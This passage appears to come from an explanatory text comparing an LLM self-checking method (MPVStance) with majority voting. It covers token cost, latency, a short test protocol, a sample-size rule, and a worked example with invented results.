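For a direct answer, the model reads 150 tokens and writes 100. If only written tokens count, the procedure is equivalent to 23 direct answers. The figure rises to 48 if a written token costs five times as much as a read token, and to 86 if both count equally. More than half of the tokens read come from retrieved documents, so cutting the searches from eleven to three would save a lot.

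Mirzaei's main comparison counted only the tokens the model wrote, which favors methods that reread their own work. Counting the tokens it read as well made the eight-answer selection method look worse. For example, with the 3B model on competition math, the method trailed voting by 16.8 points instead of 14.1.

Voting is also faster. With enough hardware, the model can write all 48 direct answers at once, while MPVStance still has to run six rounds in sequence, plus the searches. If each round takes two seconds, a user waits two seconds for the vote and at least 12 for the checked answer. The delay hardly matters when someone is labeling an archive of tweets overnight, but it would be annoying in a chat.

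### A short test protocol

A designer can run a fair test without much extra work:

1. Collect texts written after the model's training data ends, and have at least two people label each one.
2. Use a separate, smaller set to settle the prompts, the criteria and the number of rounds.
3. Save every draft and score it as the single-pass answer. If the model can reason at length, leave that on.
4. Run the checks on the same drafts. Record each changed answer, how often the checks raised an objection, the tokens read and written, and the delay.
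5. Run the draft prompt as many times as the same money would buy, and take a vote.
6. Try one more prompt that simply lists the criteria and asks the model to consider them before answering. It costs a single call, and may capture part of the benefit.

For open-ended answers, people can compare the draft with the revised version without knowing which is which, since there is nothing to vote on.

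The number of texts depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two methods, a rough rule is

n = 8d / Δ²,

where d is the share of texts on which exactly one of the methods is right. If d is 10%, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 320 texts, and a 2-point difference takes about 2,000. Mirzaei's 150 problems per test could reliably detect only differences of about five or six points.

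Suppose that a test with 1,000 new texts gives these invented results. The last column has 95% intervals from the standard error formula:

| Method | Right | Recovered | Harmed | Gain over the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 780 | – | – | – |
| Vote at equal cost | 810 | 45 | 15 | 3.0 ± 1.5 points |
| Checked answer | 820 | 70 | 30 | 4.0 ± 1.9 points |

Both methods clearly beat the draft. To compare them, suppose that only the checked answer is right on 50 texts and only the vote is right on 40. The difference is then 1.0 ± 1.9 points, so the test doesn't show that checking is better than voting. Finding out would take about 7,200 texts. Most designers would reasonably skip that larger test and choose the vote, which is faster and turned half as many right answers wrong.
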